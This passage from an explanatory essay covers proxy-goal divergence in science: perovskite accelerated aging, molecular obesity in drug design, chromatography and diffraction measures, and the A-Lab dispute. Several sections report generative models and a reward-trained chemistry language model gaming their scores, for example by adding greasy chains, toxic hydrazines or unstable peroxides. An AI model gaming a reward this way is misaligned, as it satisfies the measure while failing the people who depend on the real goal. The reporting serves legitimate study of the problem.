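For an optimizer, the bigger problem is that films can differ in activation energy. Suppose film P lasts 2,000 hours at 85 °C and has an activation energy of 0.3 eV, while film Q lasts 1,000 hours and has one of 0.8 eV. At 25 °C, P would decay 7 times more slowly and Q 184 times more slowly, so P would last 1.6 years and Q 21 years. Among films that would last equally long in use, maximizing lifetime at 85 °C favors those whose decay speeds up least with heat.

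The equation also fails if heat starts a reaction that hardly occurs in use, or if damage comes mainly from moisture, ultraviolet light or daily heating and cooling. Cakan and colleagues warn that going far above 85 °C risks causing unrealistic damage, especially to the organic ingredients in many perovskites. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *GIFT Professor Yixin Zhao's Team Publishes in Science* (2026) describes an AI system that designs cells for high efficiency and stable operation at 100 °C. Such cells tolerate heat better, but they may fail for different reasons on a roof than at 100 °C.

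Aging samples at several temperatures is a partial check. If one reaction controls the decay, plotting the logarithm of the rate against 1/T gives a straight line, and a bend suggests that a different reaction controls the decay over part of the range. The check is slow because the cooler samples last longer. With an activation energy of 0.57 eV, a film that survives 800 hours at 85 °C should survive about 2,400 hours, or 100 days, at 65 °C. A straight line between those temperatures still can't rule out a bend at 45 °C, where the panel would operate for much of its life.

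## Potency as the main target in drug design

Drug chemists work with a wider gap between proxy and goal than solar-cell makers do, because the goal is an effect in patients and clinical trials come years after the first laboratory tests. The quickest useful measurement is potency. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and changing its activity. Chemists add a compound at increasing concentrations until the target's activity falls by half. That concentration is the IC50, and potency is usually given as

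pIC50 = −log₁₀(IC50 in moles per liter).

A compound with an IC50 of 100 nanomolar has a pIC50 of 7, and one with an IC50 of 10 nanomolar has a pIC50 of 8, so each extra unit means tenfold greater potency.

Lipophilicity, or greasiness, is a compound's preference for oil over water. To measure it, chemists shake the compound with water and octanol, an oily alcohol:

logP = log₁₀(concentration in octanol / concentration in water).

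Many studies use cLogP, a value calculated from the compound's structure.

Greasy groups often line the pocket where a drug binds. When a greasy part of the drug moves out of water and into the pocket, it frees the water around it, which strengthens binding even if the fit isn't exact. A hydrogen bond, by contrast, forms only at the right distance and angle, and the drug usually has to give up a hydrogen bond with water to make it. Adding a greasy group is therefore an easy way to raise pIC50. But the same group makes the compound harder to dissolve, more likely to stick to other proteins, and more vulnerable to the liver enzymes that break down greasy substances.

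### Hann's argument about molecular obesity

In *Molecular obesity, potency and other addictions in drug discovery*, Hann (2011) argued that chemists' pursuit of potency was producing molecules too large and too greasy to become good drugs. Hann, who worked at the drug company GSK, was describing teams of people rather than algorithms.

Potency is easy to measure once an assay exists, so it is often the first result a team gets. The team then decides which compounds to make next without waiting for data on solubility, metabolism or safety.

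The next premise is that adding greasy (lipophilic) bulk is the easiest way to increase potency. Hann cites work by Ladbury and colleagues, who found that synthetic compounds bound more strongly the more greasy surface they buried in the protein. Teams have a second reason to add grease when a project moves from an isolated protein to living cells, because it helps the compound cross the cell membrane. A study of 9,598 AstraZeneca compounds found that larger molecules need to be more lipophilic to cross membranes, so a team that adds bulk for potency may then have to add grease for permeability.

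Hann then argues that greasy molecules cause more harm. In a 2007 review, Leeson and Springthorpe used data on 2,133 compounds tested against a standard panel of proteins. They counted the proteins on which each compound showed more than 30% activity at 10 micromolar. Compounds with a cLogP above 4 tended to affect more proteins than those with a cLogP below 3. Electrical charge also mattered, with bases carrying more risk than acids. Leeson and Springthorpe also compared compounds patented by four large companies with oral drugs discovered since 1990. The median cLogP was 4.1 for the patented compounds and 3.1 for the drugs, a tenfold difference in preference for oil over water, though the median molecular masses were close, at 450 and 432 daltons.

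GSK's own data on about 30,000 compounds also showed that those with a cLogP below 4 and a molecular mass below 400 had, on average, better results in tests of absorption, metabolism and toxicity.

The most direct evidence on toxicity came from Pfizer, which tested 245 compounds in animals. The table shows the odds that a compound was toxic, based on its total concentration in the blood. Polar surface area is the area around water-attracting atoms such as oxygen and nitrogen.

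| | Polar surface area above 75 Å² | Polar surface area below 75 Å² |
|---|---|---|
| cLogP below 3 | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| cLogP above 3 | 0.41 | 2.40 |

The odds of toxicity were six times lower in the safest group than in the riskiest (0.39 versus 2.40), which means that prevalence fell by a factor of 2.5, from 71% of compounds to 28%. Hann mistakenly describes this as a sixfold reduction in prevalence. When Pfizer counted only the drug not bound to blood proteins, a high cLogP roughly doubled the odds among compounds with a large polar surface, from 0.38 to 0.81. The table shows almost no effect of cLogP in that group, which makes greasiness look less harmful in itself.

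Toxicity was also becoming a more common reason for drug candidates to fail. Between 1991 and 2000, companies largely solved the problem of getting compounds into the body and keeping them there, which had been the leading cause of failure. Hann suspects the two trends are connected. Better formulation can get a poorly soluble compound into the bloodstream, and chemists can modify a greasy compound to resist the enzymes that would normally clear it. The body may then break the compound down by other routes, which can create more reactive and toxic products, so the compound still fails, but later and at greater expense.

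The last premise is that very high potency brings little benefit. Teams often aimed for a pIC50 of 9 or more, while the median for marketed small-molecule drugs was about 7.7. Hann adds that a 2011 review by Gleeson and colleagues found that laboratory potency correlated poorly with the dose patients need. In his slides, the chemist Keseru cites the same group's analysis of more than 200,000 compounds from ChEMBL, a public database, as evidence that molecular obesity depends on potency.

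### How well the evidence supports the argument

One of these datasets shows that potency correlates with greasiness, and another shows that greasiness correlates with toxicity. Together they don't establish that potency correlates with toxicity, because correlation isn't transitive. If the first two correlations are both 0.3, potency and toxicity could still be unrelated or even negatively correlated.

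Hann acknowledges that nobody can compare the compounds that teams chose for their potency with the weaker ones they passed over, because companies can afford to test very few compounds in people. The last step of the argument, to clinical failure, therefore remains an inference. The case is best graded as a divergence between proxy and goal in which people did the optimizing and others found the divergence afterwards.

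That step is also disputed. *Impact of ion class and time on oral drug molecular properties* reports that size and lipophilicity fall from research compounds to clinical candidates to marketed drugs, as one would expect if lipophilic compounds fail more often. But it gives a second possible reason, that drugs reflect the methods and standards of the time when chemists invented them. If chemists used to make smaller and less lipophilic molecules, marketed drugs would be smaller and less lipophilic than current research compounds even if lipophilicity had never caused a failure.

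Some successful drugs are large and greasy. The leukemia drug venetoclax has a mass of 868 daltons and barely dissolves in water. Hann accepts such exceptions but thinks a team shouldn't plan on its drug being one.

Keseru's figures suggest that chemists can raise potency without making molecules much more lipophilic. In the early stage of optimization, which turns a first hit into a promising lead, potency rose by an average of 1.39 log units while logP, a measure of lipophilicity, rose by 0.27. In a set of later optimizations that ended in successful drugs, potency rose by 2.08 units while logP rose by only 0.05, although the molecules gained about 90 daltons. The comparison is rough because the two groups were at different stages, but it suggests that the harm comes from how a team raises potency, which a score containing only pIC50 does not measure.

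### Ligand efficiency and its critics

Medicinal chemists responded with scores that charge a compound for its size or its grease. Ligand efficiency (LE) is binding strength divided by the number N of heavy atoms, meaning all atoms except hydrogen. Leaving out a constant that converts it to units of energy,

LE = pIC50 / N.

Lowe explains in *Derek Lowe seeks a cure for 'compound bloat'* that a compound with nanomolar potency looks less appealing if it has a molecular weight of 650, because much of the molecule contributes little to binding. A small compound with only micromolar potency may be a better starting point.

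Lipophilic ligand efficiency (LLE) subtracts grease instead:

LLE = pIC50 − logP.

A compound with a pIC50 of 7 and a logP of 2 has an LLE of 5. One with a pIC50 of 8 and a logP of 5 has an LLE of only 3, even though it is ten times as potent. Subtracting logP from pIC50 one for one has a physical rationale. If a new group strengthens binding only as much as it strengthens the compound's affinity for octanol, LLE stays the same. LLE rises only if the group fits the target better than it fits greasy surroundings in general. Leeson and Springthorpe suggested aiming for an LLE above 5. A third index, LELP, divides logP by LE, so lower values are better.

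The choice of score can change which compound ranks first. *Antimalarial Activity of 4-Metoxychalcones* lists nine related compounds. The most potent has a pIC50 of 5.71 and a cLogP of 4.17, so its LLE is 1.5, the sixth highest of the nine. The compound with the highest LLE, 3.3, has a pIC50 of 5.69 and a cLogP of 2.34. The two differ in potency by about 5%, which is too little for most assays to detect, but the first is almost 70 times as lipophilic. The same table lists an LLE of only 2.6 for chloroquine, which was a standard malaria drug for decades, so a low LLE does not prove that a compound will fail.

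Critics of ligand efficiency point out that its rankings depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose a small fragment has 10 heavy atoms and a pIC50 of 4, and a larger compound has 20 heavy atoms and a pIC50 of 7. The fragment is more efficient, at 0.40 per atom against 0.35. If the IC50 is in millimoles per liter instead of moles per liter, every pIC50 falls by 3 and the ranking reverses, with the fragment at 0.10 and the larger compound at 0.20. This happens because LE divides a logarithm, whose zero point depends on the units, by the number of atoms. LLE doesn't have this problem, since a change of units shifts every compound's score by the same amount.

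Maximizing LLE can still select poor compounds. A compound with a pIC50 of 5 and a logP of −1 has an LLE of 6, higher than either compound in the first example. But it is 100 times less potent than the first of those compounds, and it may be too hydrophilic to enter cells. Because LLE is a weighted sum of pIC50 and logP, a search that maximizes it could err as far toward hydrophilic compounds as a search for potency does toward lipophilic ones.

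### Algorithms that find greasy molecules

In automated molecular design, a generative model proposes molecules, often as strings of letters and symbols, and a scoring program rates each one. The model then shifts toward proposals like those that scored well. This cycle usually runs entirely in software, so it isn't a closed experimental loop. It can apply far more selection pressure than a laboratory because generating and scoring each new candidate takes very little time and computation.

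In a common benchmark, the generator must maximize penalized logP, which is logP with deductions for features such as large rings. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) notes that a very long carbon chain gets a very high score. Every model in its comparison reached scores well above any in the training data, and most did so by repeating one pattern many times. Nobody would want such a molecule as a drug, but *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

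Docking programs give a more realistic score by estimating how well a molecule fits a protein's pocket. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a run in which the generator Saturn optimized only the docking score for the protein ClpP. The top-scoring molecules were greasy, and the paper calls the objective "highly exploitable". This was a single demonstration run, but the best molecules from three other generators also had low drug-likeness scores, between about 0.22 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains that this can happen when a generator adds long, flexible carbon chains. These chains touch more of the protein, which raises the docking score, but they also lower ligand efficiency and make the molecule harder to synthesize.

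The resemblance to Hann's account suggests that molecular obesity doesn't depend on chemists' habits or impatience. An algorithm with neither can produce the same kind of molecule because adding greasy bulk is an easy way to raise the potency score.

The shortcut an optimizer finds depends on the score. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes a language model trained with rewards for proposing molecules with requested properties. To make a molecule more soluble, the model could add hydrazine groups, which attract water but are often toxic. To reach a specified number of oxygen atoms, it could add peroxides, which are often unstable. Handwritten rules, learned models and a standard drug-likeness score all failed to stop this. The developers instead required the rings and fragments of each molecule to resemble those of known compounds.

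### When a learned score and its controls disagree

Many generators optimize a learned score, which comes from a model trained on past assay results. Such a score can be wrong about potency itself. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, designed an experiment to detect this. They collected assay data on three proteins involved in disease, known as DRD2, EGFR and JAK2, and split each dataset in half. They then trained three models for each protein:

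- The optimization model learned from the first half, and its score guided the generator.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each model was a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active. If the generator was finding molecules with real signs of activity, all three scores should have risen together.

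The optimization score rose above both control scores for all three proteins and all three search algorithms, and the data control score sometimes stalled or fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, many high-scoring molecules contained reactive groups or chains that chemists couldn't realistically make, and one algorithm drifted toward heavy, greasy molecules. Renz and colleagues recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

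Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned whether the search had caused the gap. They set aside a tenth of the original data, added close variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and found that the models' scores already disagreed before any optimization. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. A generator that raised the optimization score by proposing ordinary molecules would therefore still have had low control scores.

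The datasets contained few active molecules, which helps to explain the disagreement. Only 40 of 842 molecules were active for EGFR, 140 of 667 for JAK2 and 59 of 842 for DRD2. After the split, each EGFR model had about 20 active molecules to learn from.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range of control scores expected at each stage if the search had not changed the original relationship between the scores. The actual control scores stayed within or above that range. The team also built two tasks in which the models agreed from the start, and in those tasks the gap largely disappeared.

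This objection challenges the causation part of the working test. The optimization score rose while the control score stalled, but the two may have been only weakly linked from the start. The objection is a good one but doesn't settle the question. The expected ranges covered 95% of cases, so a moderate effect of selection could have gone unnoticed. In the new tasks, the team also changed the starting molecules along with the data or the models, which makes it hard to say which change closed the gap. For one task, it built the two halves of the data from pairs of similar molecules. Models trained on such similar halves should agree more often, but they are also more likely to share mistakes, which makes the control less useful as a check.

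Langevin and colleagues concede that generators may still exploit errors in a score. Agreement between models also does not guarantee that a molecule makes chemical sense. Even when the scores agreed, some of the molecules in their study were poor, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing bonds between sulfur atoms.

### A larger model as the control

A more recent experiment used a much stronger control. In *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, Medina and Janet (2026) trained two models to predict pIC50 for EGFR, one on 800 molecules and the other on about 36,000. The first model guided a generator, and the second, which they call the oracle, checked the results.

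The small model's predictions rose strongly during the search, but the oracle's did not. On average, the small model's pIC50 predictions were about 0.9 higher than the oracle's, an eightfold difference in concentration, and the gap grew as the search went on. This growth fits a Goodhart effect but not a fixed disagreement between the models. Because the oracle is a model and not an assay, the true potency of the new molecules remains unknown. The oracle also has the same design as the small model, so the two may share some errors.

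The small model also estimated its own uncertainty, which rose along with its predictions. Medina and Janet tried adding certainty to the score as another objective, but this made little difference to the share of predicted hits that the oracle confirmed. They raised that share from about 50% to 75% by making the generator learn less from molecules with uncertain predictions.

In another test, they replaced the small model with an exact formula plus random error, and made the error larger for molecules unlike the training data. This time the search drifted toward the more reliable region even without guidance, probably because each molecule's error was independent. A lucky score for one molecule didn't carry over to similar ones, whereas a trained model usually makes similar errors on similar molecules.

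*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter safeguard. The team's generator optimized predicted activity against EGFR, metabolic stability and membrane permeability. Without limits, it produced molecules that had good predicted properties but looked little like the training data or known EGFR drugs. The team then gave a score of zero to any molecule too unlike the training data. The new designs often contained the central ring structure of known EGFR inhibitors, and one was an approved drug that the team had removed from the training data. However, such a rule also excludes any good molecule of a truly new type.

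### What happens when chemists make the molecules

Fewer studies test the molecules in a laboratory. In *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), Iktos, a drug-design software company, reports that molecules with high predicted activity often turn out to be inactive when made and tested. Iktos blames this mostly on over-optimized predictions, which can leave real scores flat or falling. This is a general statement and not a count of failures, but it is about real assays, unlike the experiments with control models.

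*A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (2026) reviews eight cases of generative design. In seven, researchers made molecules and tested them in the laboratory, and in four they also used X-rays to examine their structure. The most thoroughly tested molecule, RI-962, blocks a protein involved in inflammation and cell death. It worked in biochemical and cell tests and then in mice with inflammatory diseases. Most of the other cases stopped before animal tests, and none of the eight had reached human trials.

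These results show that generative models can produce molecules with real activity. They show little about Goodhart effects, because the tests came after the design and covered molecules already picked as promising. To detect a Goodhart effect, a team would also need to test molecules from earlier in the search and some with middling scores.

Feeding assay results back to the generator after each round would correct many errors in a learned score, as it does for a surrogate model, but it would do much less to prevent molecular obesity. Apart from compounds that interfere with the assay, a lipophilic molecule with a high pIC50 does bind its target strongly. A team could detect the problem early by plotting the logP of each round's best compounds alongside their potency. If both rise together, lipophilicity may account for a growing share of the potency.

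## Spectra, chromatograms and diffraction patterns as measures of the product

Many closed loops optimize only the making of a substance, which has to happen before anyone can test a molecule's potency or a catalyst's lifetime. The goal is a large amount of the right product with few impurities. An in-line instrument measures the mixture as it leaves the reactor, but its output is a less direct signal, such as the voltage from a light detector. Software converts this signal into an amount by assuming which substance produced it and how strong a signal each gram gives. Both assumptions can be sound for a team's first recipes but wrong for those the optimizer tries later.

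### Area percent in chromatography

In liquid chromatography, a pump pushes the mixture through a packed tube called a column. Different compounds take different times to come out, and a detector measures how much ultraviolet light each one absorbs. Each compound appears as a peak with area

A = k · c,

where c is its concentration and k is its response factor, which depends on how strongly it absorbs.

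The simplest score is area percent, the product's peak area as a share of the total. It requires no calibration, but it treats all response factors as equal. Suppose the product absorbs ten times as strongly as the by-product. If a fraction x of the mixture is product, then

area percent = 100 · 10x / (10x + 1 − x).

An equal mixture, with x = 0.5, reads as 91% product.

If this is the only by-product, the reading still rises whenever x does, so the error doesn't change how recipes rank. The main effect is a loss of sensitivity. Raising the true share from 80% to 90% moves the reading only from 97.6% to 98.9%, a difference that noise could hide. The problem is more serious when different recipes give different by-products.

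| Recipe | Product | By-product | By-product's absorption relative to the product | Area percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | Equal | 80% |
| B | 50% | 50% | One tenth | 91% |
| C | 30% | 70% | None | 100% |

The optimizer ranks C first, though C makes the least product. Over many rounds, the optimizer would drift toward conditions that turn the starting material into things the detector doesn't register, such as salts, gases or tar that stays in the column. If the yield fell as a result, this would meet the working test for a Goodhart effect.

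Chemists avoid the problem by adding a known amount of an inert compound, an internal standard, to every sample. With p for the product and s for the standard,

c_p = c_s · (A_p / A_s) · (k_s / k_p).

Suppose the standard's concentration is 10 millimoles per liter, the product's peak is twice as large, and the product absorbs four times as strongly. The product's concentration is then 10 × 2 / 4 = 5 millimoles per liter. If the reaction could have made at most 10, the yield is 50%, regardless of the by-products. The method also cancels errors in the injected volume, which change both peaks by the same factor. But measuring k_p requires a pure sample of the product, which a team making a new compound may not have.

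An internal standard doesn't help when a by-product leaves the column at the same time as the product. Isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement, often do this, and a mass spectrometer may not distinguish them because they have the same mass. Suppose a mild recipe gives 60% product and 5% isomer, while a hotter one gives 50% and 25%. If both compounds absorb light equally, the overlapping peaks give apparent yields of 65% and 75%, and the optimizer selects the hotter recipe even though it makes less product.

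A chemist can check by purifying the product, confirming its identity and weighing it to get the isolated yield. This takes hours and loses some material, so a team would do it for only a few recipes, which should include the winner and some from early rounds.

### Calibration models outside their range

Infrared and Raman instruments detect molecular vibrations and can monitor a mixture without separating it. Because the signals of different compounds overlap, software estimates a concentration from readings S at many wavelengths, usually with a weighted sum:

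c = b₀ + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + …

The team sets the weights b by fitting the formula to samples of known composition. The estimate is reliable for mixtures like those samples.

An optimizer tends to leave that range because it searches for better recipes than the team already has. If the best calibration sample had a yield of 60%, any real improvement lies outside the range. Reaching it may also require a hotter reactor or a new solvent, either of which can shift the signals.

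Suppose the calibration samples lacked a by-product that forms only above 90 °C and gives half the product's signal at the same wavelengths. A cool recipe that yields 70% product would be measured correctly, but a hot recipe that yields 60% product and 30% by-product would be measured as yielding 75%. The algorithm would rank the hot recipe higher and keep exploring similar ones.

Software can catch some of these errors by checking how much of a spectrum the calibration model can't reproduce. A large remainder suggests that the mixture contains something the calibration samples lacked. The loop can then send that sample for chromatography and add the result to the calibration set. But a by-product whose spectrum closely resembles the product's will leave little remainder, and this kind of by-product is also the most likely to inflate the score.

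Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) depends less on calibration, because the signal is proportional to the number of nuclei of a given type, whatever molecule they belong to. This proportionality holds only if the nuclei have time to recover between pulses. With full-strength pulses every T seconds, a nucleus with recovery time T₁ gives a fraction 1 − exp(−T/T₁) of its full signal. At T = 5 seconds, a nucleus with a T₁ of 1 second gives 99% of its signal, while one with a T₁ of 5 seconds gives only 63%. A team that shortens the wait to speed up its loop therefore undercounts molecules whose nuclei recover slowly.

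### What light reveals about nanoparticles and quantum dots

Gold and silver nanoparticles absorb particular colors because light sets their electrons oscillating, and the colors they absorb depend on their size and shape. A loop can therefore search for a recipe whose product has the same absorbance spectrum as the particles the team wants.

The instrument, however, adds up the absorption of every particle in the beam. Suppose there are three kinds of rod, measured at two wavelengths. Each short rod absorbs 3 units at the first wavelength and 1 at the second, each long rod absorbs 1 and 3, and each medium rod absorbs 2 at both. A hundred medium rods give readings of 200 and 200, but so does a mixture of 50 short rods and 50 long ones. An optimizer given the spectrum of medium rods as its target could therefore match it exactly without making any.

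Real instruments measure hundreds of wavelengths, which helps, but nanoparticle spectra are broad and overlap so much that noise can hide the differences between them. Rods of different sizes can also have similar spectra. The wavelength of a rod's main peak depends mostly on its length divided by its width, so a rod 40 nanometers long and 10 wide absorbs at a similar wavelength to one 80 long and 20 wide. Electron microscope images of a few hundred particles would distinguish them.

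Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometers across that glow when light strikes them. Smaller dots glow bluer, so color is a good guide to size. Brightness depends more on the surface. Defects there dim the glow, as they do in perovskite films, unless molecules called ligands cover them. In the flow cell, the dots float among spare ligands. Purification washes these away and can also strip some ligands from the dots.

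Suppose recipe R gives quantum dots that re-emit 90% of the absorbed photons in the flow cell and 45% after washing, while recipe S gives 80% and 70%. A loop that measures dots only in the flow cell picks R, although S is better for a display that uses washed dots. Washing every sample would slow the loop considerably, but washing the best few from each round would at least show whether washing changes their ranking.

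### When an in-line reading is good enough

There are still good reasons to use these readings. Some compounds decompose before anyone can move them to another instrument. In-line measurement also gives the algorithm a result within minutes, and errors that leave the ranking unchanged do no harm.

Sometimes the measured signal is itself the goal. A team matching a paint color or designing an optical filter wants a certain spectrum, and it doesn't matter which mixture of particles produces it. The same is true of a fluorescent marker that people will use in the same liquid the loop measured it in. Even in these cases, the color may fade after the measurement.

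### How the A-Lab decided it had made a compound

Errors matter more when the signal must identify a substance. The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic solids by mixing and heating powders, then identifies the products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so each crystal structure, or phase, produces its own pattern of peaks, and a mixture produces the sum of its phases' patterns.

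To interpret such a pattern, researchers use Rietveld refinement. Software calculates the pattern that a proposed set of phases would produce, then adjusts their dimensions and proportions to match the measurement. A common measure of the mismatch is

R_wp = √[ Σ w(y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w · y_obs² ],

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle and w is a weight. A low R_wp means that the proposed phases could have produced the pattern, but other phases might fit as well.

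*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the loop used this method. For each target compound, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots made the samples and scanned each for eight minutes. One program proposed which phases were present, and another refined the fit and estimated their proportions. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the loop counted the attempt as a success and stopped. Otherwise, an active-learning algorithm used the results to suggest new recipes.

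The fitting program was itself an optimizer. Szymanski and colleagues explain in the supplement that they trained it by rewarding it for lowering R_wp in few steps, using eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. They tested the program on three mixtures of two simple compounds, and it estimated the proportions reasonably well. Many of the A-Lab's targets contained four or more elements, and attempts to make them could produce far more complicated mixtures.

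The paper originally appeared in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the A-Lab's claimed discoveries almost immediately, then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

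Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products, the original 41 plus two made with human help. Seven would have failed the loop's own test because the target made up less than half of the sample. The group found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the other 36.

| Fault | Number of the 36 compounds |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
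| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound is already known | 3 |

The most common fault is mistaking a known disordered compound for a new ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random. The A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed structures that represents every compound as ordered, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound can look new.

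One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should show an extra diffraction peak near 21° if its magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered. The sample had no such peak. Its repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, between magnesium oxide at 4.214 and nickel oxide at 4.172. If the width changes in proportion to the nickel content, the nickel share is

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

or about one metal atom in four. The sample therefore had the intended composition, but as a random mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for years.

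The data could reveal the difference in that case, but they could hardly do so for another target, which contained lead, tin and antimony. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 per atom while antimony has 51, so the ordered and disordered versions give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with two known compounds, tin oxide and a disordered compound first reported in the 1980s. The disordered compound is related to the pigment Naples yellow. Measuring the color would probably have been enough for someone who wanted only the pigment.

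### The replies and the correction

In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, posted a reply and provided more data to support the claim that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve" (quoted in Chemistry World, 2024). That is a fair description of an engineering demonstration, but the paper also claimed a success rate, which depended on the refinements.

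*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that *Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues state that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound from the reported successes, which they had mistakenly included in the training data. After refitting the other 40 by hand, they upheld 36 and judged four inconclusive. These 36 differ from the critics' 36, which included the two compounds made with human help. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. Dairaghi gives an error rate of 12%, which seems to be five compounds out of 41, but "error" is too strong for the four inconclusive ones, since diffraction couldn't show whether the A-Lab had made them.

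The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%, and its title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". Its supplement counts 42 targets as made, including the four inconclusive ones and the two made with human help, and lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 38 of the 42.

The critics were largely right about novelty. Much of the disagreement over whether the A-Lab made its targets comes from how success is defined. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success, so by their definition many of the critics' 24 cases are successes. That definition is reasonable for a laboratory that wants a certain composition and basic structure, but not for one that wants to verify a predicted ordered crystal.

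On the poor fits, Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases they could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target. Their fits deserve more weight than those of Leeman and colleagues because they had the original data, while Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct it from published graphs. But refitting the same patterns can't overcome the limits of diffraction. Measuring which elements each phase contains would provide separate evidence.

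### Whether selection caused the errors

The A-Lab ran a closed loop, and its measure of success diverged from the goal of finding new materials. However, most of the evidence suggests a faulty criterion rather than a Goodhart effect.

Of the 36 successes that the correction upheld, 30 came from recipes based on the literature, so the active-learning algorithm did not find them. The most common fault also came from the target, not the recipe. If a compound's ordered and disordered versions have similar X-ray diffraction patterns, the first recipe that makes the disordered version will pass, so the error can occur without any search over recipes.

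The poor fits don't look like overoptimization either. Overoptimizing R_wp would produce wrong structures that fit the diffraction pattern very well, but in half of the critics' 36 cases the fitting program didn't match the pattern well.

Active learning also produced the only compound in which the critics found none of the four faults, a calcium iron phosphate. The loop avoided two slow-reacting intermediates, found a route through another, and reached a yield of 75%. It then stopped because the yield had passed the 50% threshold. Such a threshold limits selection pressure, since readings above it earn no extra credit. One compound without these faults doesn't show that active learning was harmless, and nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without it.

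Selection may still have contributed, because the loop tried about six recipes per target and stopped when one passed. If the test wrongly passed 5% of bad samples at random, six tries would give a 26% chance of at least one false success. This might account for some of the inconclusive cases.

The choice of targets probably mattered more. The team searched the Materials Project for compounds predicted to be stable but absent from a large database of known crystals. An ordered version of a known disordered compound can pass both filters. It is likely to be close to stable because the very similar disordered compound exists, and it looks unreported because the database entry describes the disordered structure. Searching for "stable and unreported" would then select for cases where "unreported" is a poor proxy for "new". This would be a Goodhart effect in the choice of targets, before the first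 experiment. Confirming it would require knowing how common such compounds are among the candidates that the filters rejected.

The case is best graded as a divergence that others found afterwards and the original team partly confirmed. The same mistake can occur without a closed loop. According to the University of Liverpool's *MIF Series*, Microsoft's MatterGen, a program that generates crystal structures, proposed a "novel" tantalum chromium oxide that was identical to a disordered compound reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

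### Reporting more than one answer

*Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes later software from the A-Lab's group that searches through combinations of known phases, refines the promising ones and reports every combination that fits the diffraction pattern well. When the pattern is ambiguous, researchers can then choose between the reported combinations by judgement or with further measurements.

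Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders. It identified every phase in 18 of them from two-minute scans and in all 20 from eight-minute scans, while a widely used commercial program did so for 16 and 18, respectively. They then tested it on 20 reaction products from the A-Lab. A human expert accounted for every peak in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and the commercial program in 7. The second test is weaker because accounting for every peak doesn't prove that the phases are right, and because the expert had seen Dara's suggestions.

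A loop that needs a single number can't easily use a list of possible answers. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), language models chose recipes for lithium compounds using Dara's analysis, and the software passed on only the combination of phases with the lowest R_wp. The software found the main phases in every pattern but sometimes assigned several phases to one peak or missed minor impurities. The models also received the R_wp value, which at least showed when a fit was poor.

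Other recent projects have kept people involved. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of reactions from the A-Lab, two experts independently judged each scan, and researchers refitted the patterns that the software had got wrong. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) reports that a diffraction specialist checked every automated fit in a study of 240 syntheses, including against alternative phases. Such checks are practical for a few hundred samples, but waiting for a specialist after every scan makes an automated loop much slower. A team could instead have the specialist check only the samples for which another explanation fits the data nearly as well as the target does.

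## Test conditions that differ from conditions of use

Accurate measurements of the right substance can still mislead a search if the test conditions are unlike the conditions of use. Enzyme engineers have a maxim for this problem, "you get what you screen for." A better detector doesn't help, because the readings are already correct. The team has to change the temperature, the vessel or the material it tests.

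Frances Arnold's group at the California Institute of Technology pioneered directed evolution, in which researchers make random changes to the gene for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. They test up to thousands of variants and use the best as parents for the next round. Testing so many requires a fast signal, so researchers often replace the substrate, the substance the enzyme is meant to act on, with a model substrate that releases a dye or dissolves easily.

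### Enzymes selected on model substrates

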